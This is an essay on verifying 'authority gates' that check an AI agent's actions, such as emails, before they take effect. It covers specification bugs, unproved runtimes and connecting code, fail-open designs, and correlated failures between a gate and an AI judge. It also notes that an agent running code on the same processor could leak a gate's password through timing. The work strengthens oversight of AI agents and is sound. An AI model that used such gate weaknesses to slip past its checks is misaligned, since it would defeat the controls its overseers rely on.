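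Another of the bugs was an incorrect rule. A validity condition for a block of memory referred to the length of the data instead of the block's capacity. The bug report prompted a large review at Amazon, which found many similar problems.

In *IronSpec* (2024), the most systematic search for specification bugs, Goldweber, Yu and colleagues examined six formally verified open-source systems, including an Amazon encryption library, a file server and two protocols used with the cryptocurrency Ethereum. They found ten bugs, at least one in each system, and the developers confirmed all ten.

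Their introductory example is sorting. A newcomer might specify a sorting program by requiring that each number in the output be no larger than the next. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, so the verifier will accept it. The specification must also require that the output contain the same numbers as the input.

Goldweber and colleagues used three methods. An automatic checker looks for outputs that the specification leaves unconstrained, or inputs that it never mentions, and this led to five of the ten bugs. In the encryption library, for instance, the specification of the top-level "encrypt" operation was so loose that a program returning a single zero byte for every message would have passed. (The real program appeared to be correct. But the proof would not have protected anyone from a bad update.)

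Another method is closer to ordinary testing. A person writes down a case and what the specification should conclude about it, then uses the verifier to try to prove that it does. This uncovered three bugs in the specification of an Ethereum protocol that is supposed to work even if some participants cheat. The specification gave cheaters too little power in one respect and too much in two others, and the errors cancelled out, so the overall proof succeeded. When Goldweber and colleagues corrected only the first error, the safety proof failed, and they could construct a violation.

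Mutation testing found the remaining two bugs. The tool makes one small change to the specification, such as replacing "less than or equal to" with "less than", and keeps the change only if it makes the rule stricter in some way. If the original proof still passes, the program obeys a stricter rule than the written one, and a person has to decide whether the difference matters. Of the 61 changes that passed, the researchers judged 13 to be false alarms. Several of these false alarms suggested that the Ethereum proof would still pass with no cheats, which made the researchers suspicious enough to write the tests that exposed the three bugs.

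Each of the six systems had a hole in its specification, even though they were serious projects by people who knew formal verification well. The sample is small and not random, but there is little reason to expect better from the average person who configures an email gate.

Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026), in *DafnyCert*, replace the hints with evidence anyone can recheck. They call a specification strong if it permits exactly one output for every allowed input, and weak if it permits more than one output for some input. To prove weakness, their tool looks for a second program that satisfies the same specification and an input on which the two programs give different answers. To prove strength, it runs the method twice on equal inputs and has Dafny show, from the specification alone, that the outputs must be equal.

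One example is a method that calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too big. Its specification requires only that the answer not be negative. For a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the real program returns 462, but a program that always returns 0 would also pass verification. The benchmark that included this method had labelled the specification strong.

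Silva and colleagues settled the status of all 3,910 methods in two benchmarks, 91.3 per cent of them automatically, and found 3,323 weak and 587 strong. That ratio isn't an error rate, because one of the benchmarks included weak specifications on purpose. The benchmarks' wrong labels are more informative. Where people had judged each specification by hand, the figures imply that they called 185 strong, of which 19 turned out to be weak. In the benchmark with AI-generated specifications, 252 of the 359 single-method files labelled strong (70 per cent) were weak. Those labels recorded which stage of the generating process had produced the specification, not anyone's assessment of it, so the high error rate mostly reflects a lack of checking.

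Each proposed email should have one right answer, allow or deny, so a specification of the gate's decisions ought to be strong. The rule "no email goes to an unlisted address" is weak, because a gate that refuses everything also satisfies it. But strength only means that the specification settles every case, and it may settle some wrongly. This happened with one method, whose specification fixed a single behaviour that didn't match the task. Similarly, if the list still includes someone who left last year, a gate that follows a strong specification can let the file go to that person.

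### From the rule to the world

Even a perfect rule about email addresses restricts only where email can be sent. The scientist also cares about what happens afterwards, such as whether a competitor sees the data, which the gate's specification doesn't cover. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes to close this gap by equipping an AI system with three things: a mathematical model of how its actions affect the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves that, according to the model, the system stays within the specification, or at least bounds the probability that it does.

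Dalrymple and colleagues need the world model because they want to prove things about outcomes, which they acknowledge is hard. Without a world model, a proof can cover only the relation between inputs and outputs. An authority gate offers this narrower kind of proof, which is manageable because the rule that mail goes only to listed addresses holds whatever the rest of the world is like. By contrast, guaranteeing that a chatbot never gives harmful advice requires a definition of harm and a model detailed enough to predict which advice would cause it.

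Critics of the programme think it asks for proofs about how machines will behave in the world, which no engineer has ever had. They point out that such a proof is only as good as its symbolic description of that world. Engineers checked the design of the computer that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars, but nobody proved that the rover would land. Self-driving cars don't come with proofs that they won't crash. *Formal Verification is Overrated* says that proving biological designs harmless would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". The speaker likes the idea of using AI to write verified software, but doesn't accept it as a substitute for work on AI safety.

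Dalrymple and colleagues give three answers to the objection that the world is too complex to model. One is that the model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the system is proved safe relative to the model for *n* steps, then we should believe that the system is really safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This bound shrinks fast as *n* grows. With ε at one in 1,000 and 1,000 steps, it is about 37 per cent. To reach 99 per cent over the same 1,000 steps, ε has to be about one in 100,000, and someone has to justify that figure with evidence about the world, which no proof can supply.

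Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI dangerous enough to worry about must be able to carry out complicated plans reliably, which would mean that sufficiently accurate models of the world are possible. I don't find this convincing, because an attacker only needs a model good enough to find one plan that works, while a verifier needs one that covers every plan. The AI's model might also be inside a trained network that nobody can read, and they themselves rank black-box models near the bottom of their scale.

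Their last answer is that any approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This seems right, and it brings them closer to the critics than the word "guaranteed" suggests, since most critics would accept an explicit model that produced estimates. For human behaviour, which nobody can predict precisely, they suggest including a set of things a person might do in the model and proving safety for all of them. That avoids false precision, but it can make the guarantee useless. For example, if the model allows the scientist's colleague to do anything at all with an email, the only emails that can be proved safe are those that nobody could use to cause harm.

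In later replies online, defenders of the programme conceded many of the critics' specific points but predicted that attackers would grow stronger and that AI would make theorem proving and verified software easy to produce and widely available. The second prediction has held up well for proofs about software. Language models wrote all the PocketFlow proofs, and *SWE-Proof* (2026) tests whether they can resolve real software issues with machine-checked proofs. But the critics' main complaint was about the description of the world, which doesn't improve when proofs become easier to produce.

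If anything, the rules become a larger share of the remaining problem as proofs get easier. Baumann, Beckert and colleagues (2012) reached a similar conclusion in *Lessons Learned From Microkernel Verification*, based on their work on PikeOS, a small operating-system core used in aircraft. They found that their tools could handle the proofs and that specification had become the bottleneck.

AI can also help to write specifications, but it introduces errors of its own. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast*, Fan, Tran and colleagues (2026) asked language models to write the annotations that a verifier needs for 303 C functions. Only 31.4 per cent of the functions then passed, but these failures are harmless because anyone can see that a proof has failed. The models kept the intended behaviour in about 92 per cent of the conditions that state what a function requires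 and guarantees. The other 8 per cent or so are more worrying, because a condition whose meaning has changed may still pass. The models included Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is no longer a leading model, so current systems may well do better.

### How far checking reduces these errors

Emptiness checks give the most benefit for the effort. For each rule, a tool looks for an action that the agent could propose and the rule would block. If it finds none, someone should review the rule. Applied to each part of a rule, this check would have flagged the PocketFlow condition, and in the scientist's office it would flag the label that nobody applies. It would miss a rule that blocks one email but should block a thousand. Silva and colleagues note that their automatic test can also miss an empty specification when the prover fails to find the contradiction.

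Mutation tests can also detect rules that are too loose. *SWE-Proof* keeps the specification fixed, makes small changes to the correct program, and requires the verifier to reject at least 80 per cent of the altered versions. It describes this as a bound on how tight the specification is, not a measure of whether it is correct. The paper also tested the specifications on 1,709 versions of the programs from before a bug fix, and they rejected all of them. This test is more telling because the errors were real, but they had already been found. DafnyCert builds on the tool from *MutDafny* (2025), which likewise presents altered programs that pass verification as signs of possible weakness for a developer to look at.

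All such tests compare a specification with a program, so they cannot detect a mistake that appears in both. If the scientist's former colleague is mistakenly on the list in both the specification and the gate, every mutant still behaves as it should.

Separate authorship is meant to deal with this. One person or model writes the rule from the requirements, another writes the gate, and disagreements show up as failed proofs. Baumann and colleagues warn that someone who derives a specification by reading the code may copy the code's mistakes. The separation has to be checked, however. In *When Verification Is Not Agreement* (2026), one AI agent formalised eligibility rules and another implemented them, and the paper includes an audit for implementations that simply call the first agent's formula. Such a program passes verification even though the second agent has not interpreted the rules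 independently.

Two honest authors can still misread the same sentence. The PikeOS manual says that one call sets the priority of a thread, which is one of several tasks that take turns on the processor, and returns the old priority. A careful reader would assume that the returned value is the priority just before the change, but another thread may interrupt the call and alter the priority after the call reads the old value and before it sets the new one. Two people working separately from that manual could easily make the same assumption, and their specification and program would then contain the same error.

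That leaves the wrong rule and the omitted case as the hardest errors to remove, because only someone who knows what the scientist wanted can recognise them. Writing out particular cases in advance, such as "Dana left in March; would the gate let this through?", is probably the best use of a reviewer's time. It found three of the ten bugs reported in *IronSpec* that the automatic tools had not pointed to directly. Goldweber and colleagues found those ten, but nobody has counted the ones they missed. Priya and colleagues admit that they don't know how many their own search missed either. These methods do catch real errors in rules that experts had already approved, but we can't say what fraction they catch.

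## Bugs in the gate and in the software beneath it

Suppose now that the scientist's rules are right, with forty current addresses on the list and no email allowed to anyone else. Suppose too that someone has proved that the gate's source code follows those rules. The proof covers only the source code, but a machine has to block the emails, and a good deal of software written by other people sits between the two.

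A gate that checks an agent's emails depends on other software and on the processor. Connecting code turns the model's raw text into the action that the gate checks, then passes the approved message to the mail program. It must preserve the meaning at both steps. If the gate and the mail program interpret the same line of text differently, the gate approves one message and the mail program sends another. The compiler must translate the gate's source code into processor instructions that do what the source code describes. The language runtime, ready-made code that comes with a programming language, must find memory for the gate's data and read its files without damaging anything. The operating system must keep the agent's programs from altering the gate or reading its passwords. The processor must carry out each instruction as its manual describes.

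The verification boundary separates code covered by a machine-checked proof from code that people trust without one. In most software with such a proof, nearly everything mentioned in the last paragraph is on the unproved side.

### What the seL4 proof assumes

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that keeps programs apart from one another. In 2009 its developers finished a machine-checked proof that its C code matches a precise description of what the kernel should do. They later proved that it stops programs from tampering with each other's data or reading it without permission. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what has to be true for these results to hold:

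- About 340 lines of assembly code (on ARM processors) are correct. Assembly spells out individual processor instructions, and the kernel needs some to start, stop and reach the hardware.
- About 1,200 lines of start-up code leave the kernel in a proper initial state.
- The hardware works as the formal model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it.
- The kernel manages the processor's caches, its small stores of recently used data, correctly.
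- No other device overwrites the kernel's memory. Some devices can write to memory directly, so somebody has to verify their drivers too.
- The model of the hardware includes every channel through which information could leak. Only the proof about confidentiality needs this.

The developers also warn about virtual memory, the mechanism that gives each program its own view of the machine's memory. They proved the conditions they believe the kernel must meet there, but the proof tool didn't force them to find every condition, so readers have to trust that they did.

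The compiler is not on the list because the developers found a way to check its output. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* explains that on two processor families, ARMv7 and 64-bit RISC-V, they also proved that the compiled instructions match the C code. If the compiler made a mistake there, this proof would fail. The proof still requires some trust in the automatic provers that do the matching, and the developers say two of these offer less assurance than their main prover.

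The developers regard the list as a strength because anyone who wants to trust the kernel can examine a few small pieces instead of many thousands of lines. That is fair only if the items on the list are true, and the developers say outright that the last one is false.

The best-known reason is a flaw in how processors save time. A modern processor guesses which instructions will come next and starts on them early. If the guess is wrong, it throws the results away. For years programmers treated the discarded work as though it had never happened, but data it touched may still be in a cache, where reading it again is slightly faster. A program that measures such delays can work out things about memory it has no permission to read. Attacks of this kind, named Spectre, Meltdown and Foreshadow, became public in 2018. *A Formal Approach to Secure Speculation* (Cheang, Rasmussen and colleagues,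 2019) points out that these attacks combine several small leaks into one that is worse than those leaks added together.

During such an attack, the kernel can block every forbidden read, as its developers proved it would, and the secret can still leak through timing. If a gate holds the only password to the mail server, an agent that can run its own programs on the same processor might learn that password without requesting it. A narrow interface helps here too, because an agent that can only propose emails can't run such a program. Putting the gate on a separate machine also helps.

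Verifying a kernel also doesn't verify the system built on it. Andronick warns in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?* that the designer still has to choose the right policy, start the system in the right state and supply trusted components that work. An email gate running on seL4 would be one of those trusted components.

### Where the bugs were in three verified systems

A list of assumptions shows where failure could enter, and *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) looked at where it did in three research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. These systems keep copies of the same data on several servers. The rules that keep the servers consistent when machines crash or messages go missing, called protocols, are notoriously hard to implement. The developers of all three systems had machine-checked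 proofs that they had implemented them correctly.

Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for bugs, including in the protocols. They read the code, duplicated and dropped network messages, and made disk operations fail. They found 16 bugs, none of them in a protocol.

| Where the bug was | Number |
|---|---|
| Connecting code (the "shim layer") | 11 |
| Verification tools | 3 |
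| Specification | 2 |
| Proved protocols | 0 |

(The paper's text mentions four bugs in the tools, but its own list has three, which is the number that makes 16.)

Most of the bugs in the connecting code came from wrong assumptions about the network, the disk or a library. Verdi's server relied on each request arriving in one piece, and crashed when only part of one had arrived. It also separated commands with spaces and line breaks without marking the ones that belonged to a user's data, so it could process one request as several. The same confusion of data with instructions makes prompt injection possible, but ordinary software can fix it completely by stating the length of each piece of data in advance.

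Another Verdi bug is more worrying for anyone building a gate. When the server restarted, it tried to open a file with a saved copy of its data. If the operating system temporarily couldn't open the file, perhaps because too many others were open, the server treated the file as missing and carried on as if the earlier operations had never happened. A gate with the same bug that keeps a list of blocked addresses could start up with nobody blocked. The scientist's gate keeps a list of allowed addresses, so an empty list would merely stop all email.

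One crash came from code that a tool had generated from a verified program. When one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, a function on another server ran out of memory while listing the missed requests. The function was mathematically correct, but the proof didn't cover how much memory it needed.

The faults in the verification tools made the proofs worthless while they lasted, though they crashed no servers. IronFleet's build program ran the verifier on each file and read its messages. If the prover crashed, the first message reported no errors and the second reported the crash. The build program stopped reading after the first, so a crash made it accept any program, even one that asserted a falsehood. Such a crash was a real possibility because the IronFleet download included a prover that couldn't run with the libraries packaged beside it.

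Proof tools can also fail closer to the core that checks proofs. In December 2025, members of the Lean community (2025) discussed a bug that let a user of the proof tool Lean prove a false statement. The bug involved an optional command that runs compiled code instead of having Lean's small core check each step. One member said the command was already well known for such bugs, so a cautious designer can avoid it.

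Fonseca and colleagues have a good explanation for the pattern. Proved code can break its specification only if it contains a mistake and a second mistake, in the specification or the verifier, hides the first. In the connecting code, one mistake is enough to cause a bug. IronFleet, which had the least unverified code of the three systems, had no bugs in its shim layer.

Their other conclusion, that the problems lie in a few hundred lines of interface code and not in the operating system or the verifier's core, needs more caution because they excluded bugs in the operating system, the verifier's core and the hardware from the study. They also acknowledge that their results may under-represent the parts of the trusted base on which they spent less effort.

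### A proved program on an unproved runtime

Nine years later, AI was both writing the proofs and searching for the bugs. Ten AI agents wrote *lean-zip*, a file compression program, in Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof tool. They proved, among other things, that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it gives back the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, on kirancodes.me, describes how a Claude agent was set to attack the program in April 2026. The theorems and documentation were deleted first, in case the agent gave up when it learned that the code was supposed to be perfect.

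The agent ran 16 fuzzers, programs that feed altered inputs to another program and watch for crashes, for about 19 hours. In 105,823,818 runs, it found no memory errors in the Lean application code, but it found one in Lean's runtime. When a program requests memory, the runtime adds a little to the requested amount for its own records. If the request is close to the largest number the machine can represent, the sum exceeds that limit and becomes a tiny number instead. The runtime then sets aside about 23 bytes for what may be far more data, and the rest is written into neighbouring memory.

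The bug was in every version of Lean 4 up to that date, so any proof about a Lean program that used this code relied on a false assumption. The fix, released on 14 April, also added checks that turn similar overflows into crashes (Lean, 2026).

The agent also crashed *lean-zip* itself, through the parser that reads an archive's table of contents. The parser requested as much memory as the archive listed for a file, without checking that the size was real, so a 156-byte archive listing a size of several exabytes could crash the program. Nobody had proved anything about the parser. The compression theorem wouldn't have helped, since it concerns data that the program compressed itself, and this archive came from someone else.

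An email gate is similar. The proof covers its decision but not the parser, which processes the outsider's text first. The fuzzing result for the proved part is still impressive, but fuzzers mostly detect crashes and memory corruption. They can easily miss a program that runs normally but gives the wrong answer, such as a gate that allows an email it should block.

### The dispute over libcrux

Cryptographic libraries are a popular target for formal verification because they are small and a mistake in one can expose the messages of everyone who uses it. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes thirteen vulnerabilities in two such libraries, libcrux and hpke-rs, from the company Cryspen (now called "CE Labs" in the paper). Nine were in unverified code. One of these caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. Another let a counter run past its maximum and return to zero,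 so the library reused a number that must never repeat. This reuse can expose the encrypted text.

The other four were in the verified specification and proof code, and were argued over publicly. In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, a reply to an early version of the findings, Cryspen's chief research scientist acknowledged two bugs in unverified parts of libcrux and wrote that nobody had so far found any in the verified code (Bhargavan, 2026). The reply also listed what users still have to trust, including the compiler, the verification tools and the system libraries. It described nine years of experience with an older library, HACL*, which has about 245,000 lines of verified source and 1,800 lines of unverified connecting code. In that time the developers twice found errors in their specifications, and users more often found bugs in the connecting code.

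Kobeissi's firm answered within days. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* sets out three errors, and the first takes only school arithmetic to check. The algorithm, a way of agreeing on keys that should withstand quantum computers, shrinks numbers between 0 and 3,328 to *d* bits and later expands them again. Both steps divide and round to the nearest whole number. To round a division by *N*, one adds *N*/2 and then drops the remainder. Shrinking divides by 3,329, so the specification correctly adds 1,664. Expanding divides by 2^*d*, so it should add 2^(*d*−1), but the specification again adds 1,664. With *d* = 1, it expands 0 to 832, where the right answer is 0. (The firm claims that the specification is wrong on every input for all the values of *d* it lists. That is a slight exaggeration, because at *d* = 11 both formulas turn 0 into 0.)

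The second error is a missing step in the specification of encryption. The third is a supposed proof that certain numbers always fit into a single bit, although they can be as large as 4,095. A working prover would reject this proof, but it was never checked. According to Symbolic Software, the project's build settings made the prover assume the results for slow modules instead of checking them, and no automated run ever changed the setting. The project's status page still listed the module as fully verified. Symbolic Software's follow-up post, *Even More Bugs in Cryspen’s libcrux* (2026), reports another error, a faulty specification that undermined proofs about a digital-signature algorithm on Intel processors.

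Neither side's position quite fits these facts. In the first two cases the running program was correct but the specification was wrong, so the errors exposed nobody's messages. They belong with the mistaken rules of the previous section. But a user who read "verified" on the status page would have assumed that a machine had checked the proof, and according to Symbolic Software, none had. Anyone relying on a proved gate should ask when the prover last ran in full, and on which version of the code.

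Both sides also have something to sell. Cryspen markets its cryptography on its reliability, and Symbolic Software (2026) quotes it as offering "the highest level of assurance". Kobeissi's firm offers audits of cryptographic software, and Symbolic Software has released hpke-ng, a competitor to hpke-rs. The code is public, so readers can check both sides' claims. Cryspen has also conceded some points. GCVE's *GHSA-g433-pq76-6cmf*, an advisory for the corrected version of hpke-rs, credits Kobeissi with first reporting the counter problem. flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, a blog post that firmly sides with Kobeissi, quotes Bhargavan as telling The Register that "we did not do great with these advisories".

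### Cedar, a gate in commercial use

Amazon sells a gate that checks an AI agent's tool calls against rules written in Cedar, an open-source language for stating who may do what to which resource. It has been generally available since 3 March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). The gate blocks every call unless a rule permits it. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* explains that the check applies to tool traffic that goes through Amazon's gateway. The customer therefore has to make sure that the agent has no other route to its tools.

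The scientist's gate would need one rule to permit email to project members and perhaps another to forbid attachments labelled confidential. Cedar allows a request if at least one "permit" rule applies and no "forbid" rule does.

*How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) explains how Amazon checked the engine that makes these decisions. The developers wrote a simple 1,673-line model of the engine in Lean and proved properties of the model, such as that a forbid rule always beats a permit rule. Customers instead run a separate program of about 15,700 lines in Rust. The developers chose Rust because they wanted fast code that ordinary programmers could maintain, but they judged the tools for proving things about Rust inadequate. They therefore generate millions of random rules and requests every day, give them to both programs and look for differences in the results. They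 test parts that have no model, such as the parser, in other ways.

Work on the proofs uncovered four bugs, all in the validator, which checks rules for mistakes before anyone uses them. One of the four could have kept the validator running for ever. Random testing found 21 more:

- ten disagreements between the Rust program and the Lean model, six of them in the part that makes decisions and four in the validator
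- eight faults in reading rules or printing them neatly
- three cases in which the validator approved a rule that could go wrong in use

Sometimes the error was in the specification. For example, it rejected a valid way of writing an internet address, so the tests led to corrections in the specification as well as the program.

Disselkoen and colleagues also list nine bugs that the random tests missed. One is the endless loop, which a random input had almost no chance of triggering. Another is a mistake in the Rust version of "in", the operation that checks whether someone belongs to a group. The scientist's gate would use it to check whether a recipient is in the project. The proofs could not catch this mistake because they cover only the Lean model, and the random tests never produced an input that revealed it. The developers have fixed all nine bugs.

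Later bugs have affected code around the engine too. Two advisories from June 2026, GitLab's *CVE-2026-49473* (2026) and GitLab's *CVE-2026-55773* (2026), concern code for using Cedar with a web framework and with Java.

Connecting code also has to supply the facts a rule refers to, and some sources are more reliable than others. In AWS's example of a shop's customer-service agent, the customer's tier comes from a login token that the model can't alter, while the quantity ordered comes from the model's own tool call. Another of AWS's sample rules forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order date, and it also takes that date from the tool call. Unless something checks the date against the shop's records, the rule depends on the model supplying the correct one.

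### Failing open and failing closed

A broken gate can fail closed, blocking every action it cannot check, or fail open, letting those actions through. Designers can often choose which, and that choice may matter more than whether the gate has one more bug.

Cedar mostly fails closed, since it denies a request when no permit rule applies. But it ignores any rule that causes an error. Suppose the scientist's office writes a forbid rule about an attachment's "lable", a property that doesn't exist. The rule causes an error every time, so Cedar ignores it and the confidential attachment goes out to anyone on the list. The same typo in a permit rule would only have blocked some legitimate email. Cedar's validator is meant to catch such mistakes, and Amazon's agent product runs it on the rules that its AI system drafts from plain English.

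Google Cloud had a major outage on 12 June 2025 when Service Control, which checks that each incoming request is authorised and within its quota, failed closed. *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reproduces Google's report on the outage for Ventrata's customers. The programmer Willison (2025) quotes the same report, and ThousandEyes (2025), a network monitoring company, traces the outage to the same cause. On 29 May Google had added a new quota check that contained a bug. Google installed it region by region as a precaution, but the faulty code only ran when a certain kind of policy arrived, and none arrived during the rollout.

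Two weeks later someone entered a policy with blank fields. Google's database copied it around the world within seconds, and Service Control in every region read the blank fields, crashed, restarted and crashed again. Requests to many of Google's services failed because Service Control could not check them. Engineers found the cause within ten minutes and had switched off the faulty part everywhere within 40, though the largest regions took up to two hours and 40 minutes to recover. Google's first public notice was about an hour late because the outage had also taken down its status page.

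Google promised to rebuild Service Control so that it "fails open", meaning that a request can go through even if one of the checks isn't working. This makes sense for quotas, because a customer exceeding a limit for an hour does little harm compared with a worldwide outage. An authority gate is there to stop the rare email that must never be sent, so failing open would remove the protection when something has already gone wrong. But a gate that fails open, like a rule that permits too much, causes no complaints, so operators who have been through a few outages will be tempted to choose it.

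Whether a crash is harmless also depends on whether the gate fails open or closed. Nine of the eleven shim-layer bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found made servers crash or hang. In a gate that fails closed, bugs like that would stop the scientist's email for an afternoon. Lean's developers also chose to fail closed when they turned future memory overflows into crashes, since a program that has stopped can't leak anything. IronFleet's build program failed open, treating a crashed prover as a success.

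### Why bug counts are not failure rates

Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs in three verified systems and counted 555 in a one-year sample of bug reports from four ordinary ones, 12 of them in the protocols. They warn against comparing the totals. The ordinary systems have many more features and far more users to report problems, and the researchers collected their bugs differently. A count also depends on how hard people looked for bugs.

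Bugs also differ in how much harm they do. Two of the 21 that random testing found in Cedar made a formatting tool drop programmers' comments. A single bug caused Google's outage. It had no effect for two weeks, then made almost everything fail at once.

We can't calculate failure rates from these studies of bugs, because none reports how many requests the systems handled in real use. The *lean-zip* test comes closest, because it reports a number of runs. If those runs were a random sample of what users do, finding no memory errors in about 106 million of them would mean, with 95 per cent confidence, that the application code has fewer than one such error in 35 million runs. But a fuzzer is designed to generate unusual inputs, so its runs don't represent ordinary use or a careful attack.

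The chance of triggering the overflow in Lean's runtime depends heavily on who chooses the input. The bug had been in every version of Lean 4, but an ordinary user opening ordinary files would probably never have triggered it. Someone who knew about it and could choose the file could trigger it on a vulnerable program almost every time. Anyone giving a failure rate for an email gate would therefore have to specify who is writing the emails.

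## How one cause defeats several layers

Suppose the scientist keeps an AI judge behind the gate, and each lets through one in a thousand of the emails it should stop. Littlewood and Rushby warned against multiplying such miss rates, which here would suggest that only one bad email in a million gets past both.

The multiplication is right only if the two failures are independent, meaning that a miss by the gate tells us nothing about whether the judge will miss the same email. The rule that always holds is

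P(both miss) = P(gate misses) × P(judge misses, given that the gate has missed)

If the failures are independent, an email that gets past the gate has a one in a thousand chance of also getting past the judge. But if whatever gets an email past the gate also tends to get it past the judge, that chance could be one in ten, or even 100%, in which case the judge adds nothing.

Reliability engineers often allow for this with the beta-factor model. It describes two channels, their word for safety systems that work in parallel, which each fail with probability *p*. A fraction β of each channel's failures has a cause that also disables the other channel, and the rest are independent. This gives

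P(both fail) ≈ β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)²

With *p* = 0.001 and β = 0.05, the first term is 0.00005 and the second is about 0.0000009. The total is roughly one in 20,000, about fifty times the one in a million that multiplication gives. Nearly all of that total comes from the shared causes.

A third channel of the same kind would hardly help, because it shrinks only the second term. Making both channels ten times more reliable makes the pair only about ten times more reliable, compared with a hundred times if they failed independently. To bring the total down to about two in a million while *p* stays at 0.001, the engineers would have to reduce β to about one in a thousand. The model doesn't explain where β comes from, so we also need a theory of why separate designs fail together.

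### Inputs that are hard for everyone

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions at once and uses the majority's answer. Supporters hoped that teams working apart would make different mistakes. Eckhardt and Lee's *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985) showed that, even if the teams never communicate, the versions will generally fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

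They start with an imaginary population of all the programs that programmers might write for a given task. For each input *x*, let θ(*x*) be the share of those programs that fail on it. A plain email address might have a θ of zero, while an address in a rare but legal format might have a θ of 0.1.

Now pick two programs at random. On a particular input *x*, the chance that both fail is θ(*x*)², because the two picks are independent. In use, the input also varies, so we take the average over all inputs, written E:

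P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (Eθ)² + Var θ

The second step follows from the definition of the variance, Var θ, which measures how much θ differs from one input to another. Eθ is the failure rate of an average program, so (Eθ)² is the answer we would get by multiplying. The variance is zero if every input is equally difficult and positive otherwise. In any realistic task some inputs are harder than others, so multiplying gives an answer that is too low.

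For example, suppose that 1 per cent of inputs have a θ of 0.1 and the rest have a θ of zero. An average program fails on 0.01 × 0.1 of its inputs, or one in a thousand. Multiplying two programs' failure rates gives one joint failure in a million, but the true figure is 0.01 × 0.1², or one in 10,000. If the first program has failed, the input must be one of the hard ones, and the second program fails on a tenth of those. This is equivalent to a β of about 0.1, even though no team copied from another.

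Eckhardt and Lee also calculated how this affects majority voting. In one example, which they thought reasonable for real software, about 99 per cent of inputs cause no program to fail, and the average program fails twice in 10,000 runs. A majority vote among five versions reduces the failure rate about a hundredfold, but would reduce it more than 100,000-fold if the versions failed independently. Getting below one failure in a billion takes seventeen versions, whereas five would be enough if they failed independently.

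Voting can do harm. When most programs get an input wrong (θ above one half), a larger group is more likely to settle on the wrong answer. Eckhardt and Lee give a case in which a system works best with seven versions and adding more makes it worse.

The formula is hard to use on a real system. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, point out that estimating θ for even one input would take many separately written programs. The formula also describes the average pair, and a particular pair may fail on quite different inputs. An operator therefore has to measure the actual pair, which is practical only for modest targets. To show with 95 per cent confidence that two layers jointly miss fewer than one bad email in a million, the operator would need to send about three million bad emails without a joint miss. For the far lower failure rates required of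 life-critical software, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, concluded that no experiment could justify assuming independence.

### Layers that work differently

The teams in Eckhardt and Lee's model all draw their programs from the same population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let the teams use different methods, so that an input can be hard for one method and easy for another. If θ_A and θ_B are the two difficulties, then

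P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The last term is the covariance. It is positive if inputs that are hard for method A also tend to be hard for method B, and negative if they tend to be easy for B. When the methods are identical, the covariance equals the variance and the formula reduces to Eckhardt and Lee's. But if 1 per cent of inputs are hard for A and a different 1 per cent are hard for B, the two programs never fail together, which is better than if they failed independently.

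This is a good theoretical reason to combine a gate with an AI judge. The gate checks the address and the judge reads the message, so an email that is hard for one may be easy for the other. People have to measure whether real gates and judges differ enough to produce a negative covariance.

The benefit disappears when the layers share a wrong rule. Suppose Dana left the project in March but is still on the list, and one in 10,000 of the assistant's emails would go to Dana. Every gate that follows the list correctly will approve those emails, so θ is 1 among such gates. If three companies write gates from the same list in three programming languages, all three gates will let the emails through. The failure rate is one in 10,000 however many gates there are. A majority vote could make it slightly worse, because it would overrule a gate that blocked one of the emails by accident.

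A second layer helps with Dana only if it uses information from another source, such as the university's staff directory, rather than just restating the rule. In an experiment by computer scientists John Kelly and Algirdas Avizienis, programmers worked from specifications in three languages, but one person had written all three.

Keeping teams apart can also make a wrong rule more likely. Littlewood and colleagues recount that Airbus used separately developed software in the flight controls of its A320, but Boeing decided against this for the 777. Boeing's reason was that it would have had to restrict conversations between software engineers and system engineers, and those conversations help to catch mistakes in the requirements. An office runs the same risk if it forbids the people who write its gate and its judge to talk to each other, because one of them may know that Dana has left and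 be unable to tell the other.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They asked students at two American universities to write the same program without discussing it, and got 27 versions. The program reads simulated radar data and checks fifteen conditions to determine whether to launch an interceptor missile. Most of the conditions are geometric, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given size.

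Each version had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program. They counted a version as failing a test if any of its 241 yes-or-no outputs was wrong.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9 per cent of the tests. But on 1,255 tests, at least two programs failed together. If the failures had been independent, the programs' individual failure rates would imply about 126 such tests. On two of the tests, eight programs failed at once. Programs from different universities also failed on the same tests, so a shared teacher doesn't explain the joint failures.

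Some of the students had made the same mistake. One condition asks whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can check this by measuring the angle at one of the points, which is 0 or 180 degrees if they do, and more than one student forgot one of these two cases. One of the resulting programs failed 231 times and another failed 37 times. The first failed every time the second did.

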